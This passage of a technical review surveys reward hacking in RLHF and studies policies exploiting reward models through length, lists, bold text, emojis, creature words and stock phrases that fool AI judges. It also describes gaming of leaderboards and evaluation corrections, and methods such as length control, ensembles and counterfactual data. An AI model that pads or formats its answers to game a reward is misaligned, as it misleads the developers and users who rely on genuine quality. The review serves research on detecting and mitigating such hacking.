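The correction created a new loophole. Someone could cut most of a model's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only those that did well and were about as long as the baseline's. The regression would then attribute the losses to shortness and predict a high win rate at equal length. When the researchers tried this on GPT-4's answers, the altered set won 3.7% of comparisons but had a corrected win rate of 25.9%. Restricting how much the regression could attribute to length reduced this to 12.2%, over three times the uncorrected figure. A simpler correction, which averaged separately over answers longer and shorter than the baseline's, was far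 easier to attack.

Human votes needed a correction as well. On Chatbot Arena, visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. The votes feed into a Bradley-Terry regression that gives each model a strength. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the research group then running the site, added differences in style to that regression. For each feature, the difference was:

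(amount in answer A − amount in answer B) / (amount in A + amount in B)

The regression included length and the numbers of headers, lists and bold phrases. An extra 20 tokens matters more between short answers than between long ones. Length had a coefficient of 0.249, about eight times that of lists (0.031), and the coefficients for headers and bold text were lower still. When the regression left out length, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111. Much of the apparent appeal of lists therefore came from their appearing in longer answers.

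GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th place to 11th after the correction, and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th. Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. LMSYS warned that such a regression can't fully separate style from substance. Showing the working in a reasoning problem, for example, may make an answer both longer and better.

### Lists, bold text and emojis

Length is easy to count and correct for, but a reward model can favour many other features. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) removed a particular feature from answers and had preference models choose between the two versions, using 200 pairs per feature. An unbiased judge should have chosen each version about half the time. GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with bold text 89.5% of the time, the one with emojis 86.75%, and the one with a list 75.75%. Four of the six open preference models chose the version with bold text at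 least 95% of the time.

People share some of these preferences. In Chatbot Arena votes, winning answers had more bold text and lists than losing ones, although GPT-4's preferences were usually stronger. GPT-4 also favoured emojis and links, but people did not. It sometimes preferred an answer with worse content because the formatting was better.

A reward model can learn such a bias from very little data. The researchers removed every answer containing a list from a training set, and the resulting reward model chose lists 51% of the time. They then added pairs in which the answer with a list always won. When these pairs made up 0.14% of the data, the rate rose to 71.5%, and at 0.7% it was 77.5%. For bold text, the same share of 0.7% raised the rate from 57.5% to 88%.

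Training a policy increased the bias toward bold text, because adding bold text is easier than writing a better answer. The bias increased more when the policy kept generating new answers for the reward model to score. After one round on 20,000 prompts, such a policy was about as biased as one trained on a fixed set of answers to 60,000 prompts, and further rounds made it more biased.

ODIN's method also works here if it is given a count of the feature to remove. Zhang and colleagues used counts of bold words and list items in place of length. Bold text is so rare that many batches contain none, which made the correlation unstable, so they grouped pairs by whether the feature appeared and skipped the correlation term when it was absent. The reward model's preference for bold text fell from 89% to 50.5%, and for lists from 92.5% to 53%, with little or no loss of accuracy elsewhere. Deleting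 every pair with these features removed 57% of the data and produced a worse reward model.

### The Llama 4 dispute

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised a high score on Chatbot Arena. The score came from an experimental version tuned for conversation, which differed from the model people could download. LMArena, which had taken over the site, said Meta should have made this clearer.

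The same month, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended style control to emojis and emotional tone, and the experimental Llama 4 model dropped in the rankings. In one of LMArena's examples of a "very positive" tone, a user asked which actor had a Doberman called Kirk. The chatbot called the question delightful, named James Dean, and added a couple of hundred words about the dog, with several emojis.

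Voters preferred a very positive answer to a neutral one 64% of the time. But when the regression included every feature, a very positive tone had a coefficient of only 0.029, compared with 0.238 for length. The coefficient for emojis was close to zero. On this evidence, tone also helped answers win votes, but length still mattered far more.

Like the earlier style analysis, this one was observational, so cheerful answers may also have been better in other ways. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) criticised the site more broadly, suggesting that design choices and concessions to large providers had gradually made the rankings less reliable. So the Llama 4 episode reflected both the rules for entering models and what voters liked.

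### OpenAI's goblins

A reward for personality led one model family to overuse the names of creatures. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, and "gremlin" rose by 52%. Creatures were mentioned even more with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI traced many of the mentions to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the uses of "goblin".

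OpenAI had trained this personality with a reward for playful, nerdy language. In 76.2% of the datasets the company checked, this reward gave higher scores to answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" than to answers to the same problem without those words. Nobody had meant to reward mentions of creatures, but the reward model had apparently learned to treat them as a sign of the desired style.

The habit then spread beyond the Nerdy personality. During training, mentions rose by almost the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt, even though the reward applied only with it. OpenAI thought its data pipeline had reinforced the habit. Developers often reuse a model's own answers as examples for later training, and OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the examples used for GPT-5.5, as well as mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

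OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creatures, and filtered the training data. But it had started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause, and mentions of goblins became more common again in that model, which never had the Nerdy option. OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool Codex not to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant to the request (quoted in Willison, 2026).

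The goblins came from a new reward with a new flaw, not from length control, and a developer checking for length, lists and bold text would have missed them. The case also shows that a fix can come too late for the next model, since removing the faulty reward didn't remove the examples already in GPT-5.5's training data.

### Length in reasoning models

Reasoning models also write more as they train. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained with reinforcement learning directly on a base model, gave steadily longer answers during training, and many people took this as a sign of better reasoning. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that part of the growth had a different cause.

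DeepSeek used an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each question, the policy writes a group of answers, and the verifier gives each one a reward R. The algorithm compares each reward with the group's average and spreads the result over the answer's tokens:

push per token = (R − group mean) / (group standard deviation × answer length)

A positive push makes the tokens more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. Suppose two answers in a group of four are right and score 1, and the other two are wrong and score 0. The mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each right answer gets a total of +1 and each wrong one −1. Each token gets −0.005 in a wrong answer of 200 tokens, but only −0.0005 in a wrong answer of 2,000 tokens.

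Per token, then, training penalizes long wrong answers less than short ones and rewards short right answers more than long ones. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found the same bias in GRPO and identified wrong answers as an important source of it. A simpler training method also produced longer outputs when it used both right and wrong answers than when it used only right ones.

Liu and colleagues removed the division by length. They also removed the division by the standard deviation, which gave extra weight to questions that were nearly always right or nearly always wrong. With the revised algorithm, called Dr. GRPO, wrong answers stopped getting longer, and reasoning performance did not decline. *What Broke & Why* (November 2026), a practical guide, still recommends this change when answers are getting longer but accuracy isn't improving.

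The fault here was in the training algorithm's formula, where the researchers could find it by reading, whereas length bias is a fault in a reward model. The verifier gives a long wrong answer the same zero as a short one, so the policy gains no reward by padding a wrong answer, and strictly speaking this isn't reward hacking. The researchers also found the same division by length in several popular implementations of PPO, some from before GRPO, so it may have distorted answer lengths in other training runs.

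Some of the growth in length may still have been useful, because a hard problem can need a long chain of working. But Liu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers were not necessarily more accurate when it went back over its own work. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compared training only on right answers with training only on wrong ones. The differences in performance remained under the corrected algorithm, which removes the division, so length bias did not fully explain them.

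Some developers go further and reward shorter reasoning directly. *RPO* (2026), a method for speeding up the training of reasoning models, includes length-based rewards within each group of answers. With these rewards, RPO made models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters more accurate than GRPO or a popular variant of it did, averaged over three runs. Without them, RPO could lose some accuracy. Length rewards are safer in this kind of training than in RLHF, because a model that skips necessary steps will usually get the answer wrong and lose the main reward.

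### Scoring length control

Length control reduced the bias toward long answers in most of the experiments. The best methods almost removed the correlation between reward and length, and policies wrote shorter answers. The improvement was sometimes incomplete. In one run with Gemma 2, a Google model, Huang and colleagues' correction cut the average answer from 2,365 characters to 1,798, still above the average of 1,521 before DPO.

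Length control probably preserves quality, although most of the evidence comes from language models acting as judges. Benchmarks with fixed answers give some independent support. In the same Gemma 2 run, DPO with the original scores lowered the average over eight benchmarks from 63.7 to 58.9, while DPO with the length-corrected scores lowered it only to 60.8. ODIN's policies also did about as well as their starting model on tests of knowledge and reasoning.

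There is little evidence that the gain survives stronger optimisation. The calibration and curve-fitting experiments mostly used DPO on a fixed set of answers or selected the best of eight, which is fairly light optimisation. Chen and colleagues used reinforcement learning, but they compared the best checkpoints from many runs, so their results don't show what happens if training continues. In the work on overoptimisation in DPO, the length correction didn't prevent quality from eventually falling.

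Length control does worst on the test of whether another exploit takes length's place. Huang and colleagues compared a reward model with a version that another group had retrained to remove several known biases, including length bias. They measured how much each version's verdicts changed when models were told to be brief or wordy, and the retraining cut this from 30.0% to 15.3%. But Zhang and colleagues found that the retrained version chose answers with lists 84% of the time, up from 68.5%, though its preference for bold text fell from 95.5% to 77.5%.

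The experiment where a length penalty made a policy overconfident is more direct evidence of substitution, because the new fault appeared in the policy's behaviour. Many of the other surface features were present before anyone controlled for length. A policy can still exploit the others after one is corrected, and the methods that work best require someone to identify and measure the feature first.

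## Did combining several reward models stop reward hacking?

In a reward ensemble, the developer trains several reward models and combines their scores for each answer into one reward. An odd phrase may raise one model's score but not the others', in which case the policy gains little from using it. Unlike length control, an ensemble doesn't require anyone to spot the biased feature first.

### Why an ensemble should help

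Each reward model's score is the answer's true quality plus an error. If the errors are independent, some scores will be too high and others too low, and averaging them cancels much of the error. It is also safer to lower the reward when five models trained for the same job give an answer very different scores, because at least some of them must be wrong.

There are three common rules for combining the scores:

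- The mean counts every model equally.
- The minimum takes the lowest score, so an answer has to do well with every model.
- The mean minus the standard deviation lowers the reward when the scores are spread out.

Suppose answer A is good, with a true quality of 1.0, while B and C are poor, at about 0.2 each. The fifth reward model badly overrates B, and all five overrate C.

| | Five scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus standard deviation |
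|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: good answer | 1.0, 1.2, 0.9, 1.1, 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.86 |
| B: one model errs | 0.3, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 4.5 | 1.1 | 0.1 | −0.60 |
| C: all five err | 1.9, 2.1, 2.0, 2.2, 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.86 |

A policy trained on the fifth model alone would learn to write answers like B. A scores well above B on both the minimum and the mean minus the standard deviation. B has a slightly higher mean than A only because the fifth model's error is so large. If that model had given B 3.5 points, A would have had the higher mean. But C beats A under all three rules, and its scores are no more spread out than A's.

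Real ensembles fall somewhere between B and C, depending on how strongly the models' errors are correlated. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, start from a standard formula for the error of the mean. With J models, an error variance of σ² for each, and an average correlation of ρ between their errors:

variance of the mean's error = σ² · ( 1/J + ρ·(J − 1)/J )

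J reward models with a pairwise correlation of ρ are equivalent to J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent ones. Five models with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 1.67 independent models, and adding more with the same correlation could never bring the total above 2.

Optimisation magnifies the error that remains after averaging the reward models. If the errors are normally distributed and independent from one answer to the next, the ensemble's largest error among n answers grows roughly as √(2v · log n), where v is the variance of the mean's error. Averaging five such models with independent errors would take about 10 billion answers to produce an error as large as a single model's largest among 100. If the models' errors had a correlation of 0.5, it would take only about 2,150.

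Afrin and Shihab also proved that the scores alone can't reveal an error shared by every model. If all five models score an answer 2.0, it may deserve 2.0, or it may deserve 0.2 and every model may be overrating it by 1.8. The scores are identical in both cases, so no rule for combining them can tell the cases apart. Distinguishing them requires outside evidence, such as a known correct answer.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that the closer a proxy is to the true reward on average, the better the gain from training carries over to the true reward. The paper uses this result to explain why averaging reward models reduces reward hacking.

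### A favourable result with synthetic labels

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) used the design of Gao and colleagues, in which a large "gold" reward model stands in for human judgement. The gold model had 7 billion parameters and labelled pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts. The main experiments used proxy reward models with 44 million parameters and a policy with 1.4 billion. Because human labellers often disagree, the researchers also ran a version with 25% of the labels flipped.

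Each ensemble had five reward models trained on the same data. They differed only in the random seed for fine-tuning, which set the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the data. The researchers compared combining the five scores by taking their mean, their minimum, or their mean minus a multiple of their variance.

The first experiments used best-of-n selection with up to 12,500 answers. The gold score never turned down when the reward models' scores were combined by taking the minimum or by penalising variance. Taking the mean also prevented a downturn with clean labels, but it led to overoptimisation with noisy ones. With clean labels, combining reward models gave final gold scores up to about 30% higher than the average for single models. With noisy labels, they were up to about 75% higher.

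Overoptimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, taking the minimum reward or penalising variance across the reward models reduced overoptimisation but didn't eliminate it. Adding a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01, eliminated it without a notable loss of performance. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2 to eliminate it and lost a good deal of performance.

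With noisy labels, disagreement among the five models, measured by the variance of their scores, rose about 2.5 times when the policy trained on the mean, but only about 20% with the variance penalty. This fits the theory. The policy trained on the mean drifted towards answers that only some of the models overrated, and the penalty prevented most of that drift.

The benefit remained with larger reward models and different amounts of data, and four or five ensemble members seemed to be enough. Coste and colleagues (ICLR 2024) concluded that the conservative rules had "practically" eliminated overoptimisation in best-of-n selection.

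### A harder test with human preferences

In a study revised in 2024, Eisenstein and colleagues asked whether the members of an ensemble need to differ in more than the random seed used for fine-tuning. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each model five times per task, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size.

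The study compared two types of ensemble, each made of five reward models. In a pretraining ensemble, each model came from a different pretraining run, while in a fine-tuning ensemble, all five came from the same pretraining run. The study tested both types on summarising Reddit posts and on helpful dialogue, using human preference labels, and on summarising news, using a reward model that judged whether the article supported the summary.

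Combining the scores required adjusting the training loss. The Bradley-Terry model depends only on the gap between two scores, so one reward model could score every answer to a prompt 3 points higher than another does and still make the same predictions. Taking the minimum would then always give the lower-scoring model's score. To prevent this, the researchers added a term that keeps the sum of the two scores in each pair close to zero.

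The reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test pairs. For summaries, the largest ones averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But they made very different choices under optimisation. When picking the best of 64 summaries, two models from the same pretraining run chose the same summary 43% of the time, compared with 26% for two models from different runs. So models that share a pretraining run seem to share many of their errors.

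The table shows how often the selected answer beat one from the starting model, using the largest reward models and averaging their scores. A still larger T5 reward model judged the comparisons.

| Reward used for selection | Summaries, best of 64 | Dialogue, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Average single model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Fine-tuning ensemble | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Pretraining ensemble | 90.0% | 81.6% |

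How an ensemble combined its members' scores mattered less than what made the members differ. Taking the mean usually gave the best or nearly the best results, and taking the minimum was generally worse. PaLM 2, a Google model that had not been trained on the preference data, also rated the ensembles' choices above those of single reward models.

### The hacks that survived

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked at what policies trained on a pretraining ensemble had learned to write. They found several habits that the ensemble had not prevented:

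- In helpful dialogue, the share of answers in list format rose to about 50%. In the human preference data it was about 8%, for preferred and rejected answers alike.
- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length. The longest passage copied from the post also doubled.
- News summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers. A vague summary gives the reward model fewer claims to find fault with.

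Policies trained on individual reward models from the ensemble mostly picked up the same habits. These habits appeared only weakly, if at all, in the preference data. For instance, preferred Reddit summaries were only slightly longer than rejected ones, and both were much shorter than the summaries the trained policies wrote.

The researchers' explanation is that ensembles measure uncertainty well near the boundary between preferred and rejected answers but poorly for answers far from the training data, where every member has to extrapolate and all of them may do so in the same direction.

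Suppose five reward models have learned to add 0.08, 0.09, 0.10, 0.11 and 0.12 points for every ten extra words. This hardly matters in the training data, where answers differ by about ten words. But the models add 2.4, 2.7, 3.0, 3.3 and 3.6 points to an answer with 300 extra words. The mean is 3.0 and the standard deviation is 0.42, so subtracting the standard deviation from the mean removes only 14% of the undeserved reward.

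### Why the two studies disagree

The two studies differ more in their conclusions than in their measurements. In both, ensembles did better than single reward models, but some overoptimisation remained in reinforcement learning when the KL penalty was weak or absent.

The studies probably reached different conclusions mainly because their labels came from different sources. Coste and colleagues simulated human disagreement by flipping labels at random, so the errors had no pattern that all five reward models could learn. Real people tend to prefer lists or longer answers, and every reward model in an ensemble can learn that preference.

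The gold model also both labelled the data and scored the results. If it overrated long answers, padding would have raised a policy's gold score instead of being counted as a hack. Eisenstein and colleagues saw a milder version of this problem. Their T5 judge, which was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles, detected less reward hacking in their policies than PaLM 2 did.

Reward model size may explain the disagreement about the minimum. In the Google experiments, the conservative rules slightly outperformed the mean only with smaller reward models on Reddit summaries. Coste and colleagues used even smaller proxy reward models in their main experiments, so those models' scores were probably noisier, and the conservative rules handle noise well.

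The studies also optimised differently. Coste and colleagues tracked the gold score during a single training run as the policy moved away from its starting point. Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate policy roughly to convergence for each KL weight, because a policy partway through training may not yet have found every exploit it could. They also counted specific habits in the answers. A policy could write half its answers as lists even if its gold score never declined.

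The study with less favourable results is the better guide for someone training a chatbot on human preferences, because it used human labels and checked the policies' outputs.

### Cheaper ensembles and averaged weights

Running five reward models takes about five times as much computing power as running one, and a pretraining ensemble also needs five pretraining runs. Much of the later work tried to get the benefit with less computing power.

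*WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) averaged the reward models' weights instead of their scores, which produced a single network that takes no more compute to run than an ordinary reward model. A policy trained with it won 79.4% of comparisons against a policy trained with a single reward model. The reward models must share the same pretraining for their weights to be averaged usefully, so the method can't use the variation between pretraining runs that had helped most in the Google experiments.

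Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, tested weight averaging along with other reward methods designed to be robust. They trained a model to write better answers when it mentioned "AI" and worse ones when it didn't. GPT-4.1 then ranked the answers for quality. When two answers had similar content, it usually chose the one without the word. But in the resulting preference data, answers with the word beat answers without it in 41% of pairs and lost to them in 0.12%.

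An ordinary reward model trained on these pairs gave the version with "AI" a higher score 77% of the time, even when the rest of the answer was similar. Reinforcement learning then raised the share of answers containing the word from 19% to nearly 100%. Neither weight averaging nor the other methods tested removed the bias without lowering quality, probably because every reward model in the average had learned from the same data, in which the word was correlated with quality.

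Other researchers kept separate scores but shared most of the network. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) put three output layers on one reward model and reduced overoptimisation compared with a standard single model. *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024) gave each member a small set of extra weights, called a LoRA adapter, and trained the adapters to differ. It penalized the policy for answers on which the members disagreed, in addition to the KL penalty. According to *UMM-RM* (2025), a comparison of the two designs found adapters more effective against reward hacking than separate output layers.

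### Tests from 2026

Newer experiments often use language models as judges instead of reward models. These judges can come from different companies and be trained on different data, so in principle their errors should be less alike than those of five copies of T5.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much the errors of language models used as judges overlap. Nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged whether one sentence followed from another. Kohli compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people on each of 1,000 items. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent.

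The nine-judge panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. In a simulation where the judges' errors were independent, the figure was about 94%. On two other datasets, the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. The panel is still somewhat useful when a developer lacks the labelled data needed to identify the best judge. On a test of preferences between answers, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.0 independent ones.

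Unlike those judges, the ones in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) provided the reward for training a 4-billion-parameter model on school mathematics. The judge received the model's solution without the correct answer, and the reward was the log of the probability it gave to "Yes" when asked whether the solution was right. With the model acting as its own judge, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. When training continued for much longer, the reward kept rising but accuracy collapsed, and the solutions filled up with phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

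The researchers then averaged the log probabilities that four judges from different model families gave to "Yes". This rule is fairly conservative, since a judge that gives "Yes" a 1% chance contributes −4.6, while one that gives it 99% contributes −0.01. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training because the policy found stock phrases that most of the judges accepted.

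Outside evidence did help. When the researchers showed the single judge the correct answer for 10% of the prompts, accuracy stayed stable, and with 1% it declined only slightly.

Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, found that judges shared an error that pushed models towards saying too little. They trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, to answer factual questions or say "I don't know", which always earned half a point. Judges set to be strict tended to reject correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. When one judge rejected a correct answer, at least two of three other judges usually rejected it too.

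A majority vote of five judges therefore rejected ten or eleven of the twelve correct training answers of this kind. Models trained on the vote refused to name 85% and 95% of the former capitals they had known, on questions absent from training. In comparable runs with single judges, the models gave the right capital at least 90% of the time when the researchers blocked the words "I don't know". Overall accuracy and refusal rates looked normal.

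Combining reward models helped slightly. Afrin and Shihab used five reward models from three model families to choose among 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. Together, the five picked a correct answer about 3 percentage points more often than single models did on average, and their scores overstated quality by less. No other way of combining the scores clearly picked better answers than taking their mean. Only 3% of the answers were correct, so the test left little room for improvement. In a separate experiment, four reward models were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. That may be an underestimate, because the researchers measured errors against another reward model, and any noise in its scores looks like an error shared by all four.

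### Scoring ensembles

Ensembles of reward models narrowed the gap between the reward and the true quality in most experiments. They did badly at reducing a particular symptom, such as overuse of lists or overly long summaries, whenever the models in the ensemble shared its cause. Output quality generally stayed the same or improved, and the main drawback was the extra computing power required.

Whether an ensemble keeps improving policies under stronger optimisation depends on how good its reward models are. In the dialogue experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues, weakening the KL penalty from 0.025 to 0.01 lowered the score of policies trained on the largest single reward models from 2.32 to 2.25, but raised the score with a pretraining ensemble from 2.55 to 2.65. Any fall in the ensemble's score would come beyond the range they tested. On Reddit summaries with the smallest reward models,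 weakening the penalty from 0.03 to 0.01 lowered both scores, but the ensemble's fell less, from −0.34 to −0.82, compared with −0.46 to −1.78 for single models.

Another exploit can still take over, because an ensemble removes exploits that work on only one reward model and leaves those that work on all of them. As training continues, the policy will tend to find the remaining exploits, as it did with the stock phrases in the mathematics experiment. These are also harder to notice because the reward models' scores agree.

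Judges from different model families can still share a fault if they all follow the same instructions. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), judges given a written list of criteria preferred the trained model's answers, while judges without the list preferred the answers the model gave before training. The judge that researchers use to check the result can also be fooled. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifiers, describes policies trained with reasoning models as judges. The policies' answers fooled the stronger "gold" judge and won 89.6% of comparisons on a public test of creative writing.

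## Did better preference data remove the biases?

An ensemble can't remove a bias that all of its reward models learned from the same data, but changing the data might. Developers have collected new comparisons of the current policy's answers, added artificial pairs that break false correlations such as "longer is better", and labelled answers more carefully. These changes address different faults, so fixing one can leave the others in place.

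### Fresh comparisons from the current policy

LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) found in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* that reward models were less accurate on both unfamiliar prompts and unfamiliar answers, and that unfamiliar answers reduced accuracy more. RLHF makes answers less familiar as it trains the policy, moving them away from the ones the reward model learned from.

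Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reported that reward models became less reliable at high scores, and attributed this to a shortage of high-scoring examples. To address this, the researchers trained the best policy they could, asked crowdworkers to compare its answers, added those comparisons to the old ones, trained a new reward model and a new policy on the mixture, and then repeated the process. Because RLHF makes a policy's answers more alike, they collected comparisons of answers from several versions of the policy at once.

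Suppose the old data contains answers of 50 to 200 words, and the longer one usually wins because it has more detail. The policy learns to write 400 words, half of them repetition. In the next round, crowdworkers compare a 400-word answer with a 250-word one from an earlier version of the policy and prefer the shorter one. The reward model is now trained on comparisons that include long answers, where before it could only extrapolate. This correction works even if nobody predicted the padding, as long as the crowdworkers notice it.

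To check that the benefit didn't come simply from having more data, the Anthropic researchers trained two 52-billion-parameter policies, each using about 44,000 comparisons. One used only comparisons from the base dataset, while the other used an even mixture of data from the base dataset, answers picked by best-of-n selection, and answers from RLHF policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture. Even with fresh data, crowdworkers' ratings of the policies didn't match the reward models' predictions.

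Fresh comparisons also get harder to label. The final reward model agreed with crowdworkers on 74% of comparisons from the base dataset, 70% of those from best-of-n selection and 67% of those from RLHF policies. Meta collected over a million comparisons in 14 weekly batches for *Llama 2* (2023) and saw the same trend. As the chat model improved, annotators rated a much larger share of pairs "negligibly better or unsure".

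What crowdworkers are asked to choose also matters. For Anthropic's harmlessness data, crowdworkers tried to provoke the model and then picked the *more* harmful of two replies. This taught the reward model what to avoid but not what a good reply to a harmful request looks like. Some early policies recommended therapy whenever a user showed any displeasure. More comparisons of the same kind would probably not have helped. The researchers partly solved the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts.

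*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested whether repeated rounds of RLHF end overoptimisation or only postpone it. A 7-billion-parameter gold model provided the preference labels in place of people, and each of the four rounds added labels for answers to 1,000 prompts. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the proxy reward models had 70 or 160 million.

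The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed with each round. Beyond a KL of about 200, the first-round policy's gold score fell below zero, while fourth-round policies' scores stayed above zero when each round restarted from the original model. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth with every method the researchers tried.

Pooling the comparisons from every round worked better than using only the newest ones. Averaging the reward models from successive rounds was no better than using the latest one, except with larger reward models, where it worked almost as well as pooling the data. Restarting the policy from the original model each round was the safest choice. When the researchers kept training the previous round's policy instead, it overoptimised again in the second round and never recovered, even though its reward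 model was retrained on newer data. OpenAI's goblins were a similar case, in which fixing the reward didn't undo what the policy had already learned.

These results are probably a best case for fresh data, because the gold model's labels contained no human error.

### Pairs built to break false correlations

New comparisons still come with whatever correlations raters and policies produce. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, argued that ordinary preference data often can't show whether a feature such as bold text makes people prefer an answer or merely accompanies good answers. In a simplified version of their argument, two things can determine which answer wins:

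P(answer 1 beats answer 2) = σ(a·S + b·A)

If the answer that serves the prompt better always has more of an unrelated feature, such as length or formatting, and the two differences are always equal, the preference data can't separate them. A reward model that scores answers only on the unrelated feature will fit the data as well as one that scores them on how well they serve the prompt.

The way out is to add pairs in which S and A come apart. Liu and colleagues did this by swapping answers between prompts:

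1. They shuffled the dataset twice, giving each prompt its own two answers plus four written for two other prompts.
2. They paired each of the prompt's own answers with each of the four others and labelled the prompt's own answer the winner. This gives eight new pairs.
3. They paired the four other answers among themselves and labelled each pair a tie, since none of them answers the prompt. This gives six more.
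4. They ran an ordinary reward model on a random half of the new pairs and kept only those where its predicted probability was off by at least 0.2.

For a prompt about boiling an egg, the answer "about nine minutes" is now labelled better than a neatly formatted guide to changing a tyre. Two tyre guides are labelled a tie for the egg prompt, even if one was labelled better for the tyre prompt, so formatting alone no longer predicts the label.

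Singhal and colleagues had tried this on a small scale, adding 25% more pairs, with mixed results. Liu and colleagues expanded their data from 700,000 pairs to 2.4 million and trained a 9-billion-parameter reward model. The table compares the two reward models using answers selected with them or written by models trained with them. Lengths are in characters, and win rates are length-controlled AlpacaEval scores.

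| Use of the reward | Ordinary: length | Ordinary: win rate | RRM: length | RRM: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 8 | 3,072 | 36.9% | 1,770 | 47.7% |
| Best of 64 | 2,992 | 40.5% | 1,770 | 62.8% |
| DPO | 2,416 | 33.5% | 1,723 | 52.5% |

RRM's lead grew from 11 points with 8 answers to 22 points with 64, so the fix helped more as optimisation got stronger, at least over this modest range. It also beat ODIN's 48.3% under DPO, without specifically targeting length. The ties contributed little, since leaving them out lowered the DPO win rate by less than a point.

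The researchers also planted a bias by adding "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the winning answers. An ordinary reward model trained on this data favoured answers with that opening, but RRM was much less affected.

With RRM, average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%, but accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. The method also wouldn't isolate flattery such as agreeing with an opinion the user has just stated. It swaps answers between prompts to target features unrelated to the prompt, and this kind of flattery depends on the prompt.

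Later methods rewrite answers instead of swapping them. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) had a language model list the qualities that matter for a question, such as factual accuracy, and then make an answer better or worse on one of them. They labeled the improved version as preferred to the original, and the original as preferred to the degraded version. They also used pairs labeled as ties, in which neither answer was relevant to the question.

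They retrained RRM on another dataset for comparison. With a 9-billion-parameter model, RewardBench accuracy was 81.2% for ordinary training, 82.5% for RRM and 87.8% for the new method. RRM gained less over ordinary training than in its original study, and did slightly worse than ordinary training on safety questions. In best-of-n selection with either 4 or 32 answers, GPT-4 preferred the new method's choice about twice as often as the ordinary reward model's.

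Even so, the new method's accuracy fell by about a fifth when the researchers edited the test items in ways meant to preserve their meaning, by paraphrasing them or adding irrelevant text. RRM's accuracy fell only slightly more, so both reward models were still sensitive to changes that shouldn't matter.

Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs in which neither answer had a particular known fault, had GPT-4o rewrite the losing answer to include it, and trained the reward model to prefer the original winner. On average, the share of test pairs on which reward models disagreed with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. It fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length.

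Disagreement between the reward models and people rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for list formatting and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The models had already given lists about as much weight as people did, and flattery less. The new pairs reduced both weights, which moved the models further from people's preferences. Developers can therefore make a reward model worse if they assume it overvalues every suspicious feature.

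*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) found RRM's swapped answers effective too. It also found that adding adversarial examples to the training data made reward models harder to hack and led to better policies.

### More careful labels

Another approach is to start with better judgements. In the HelpSteer2 dataset, for instance, people rated answers separately on qualities such as correctness and verbosity. Skywork-Reward combined HelpSteer2 with other selected datasets into a collection used to train many of the best open reward models.

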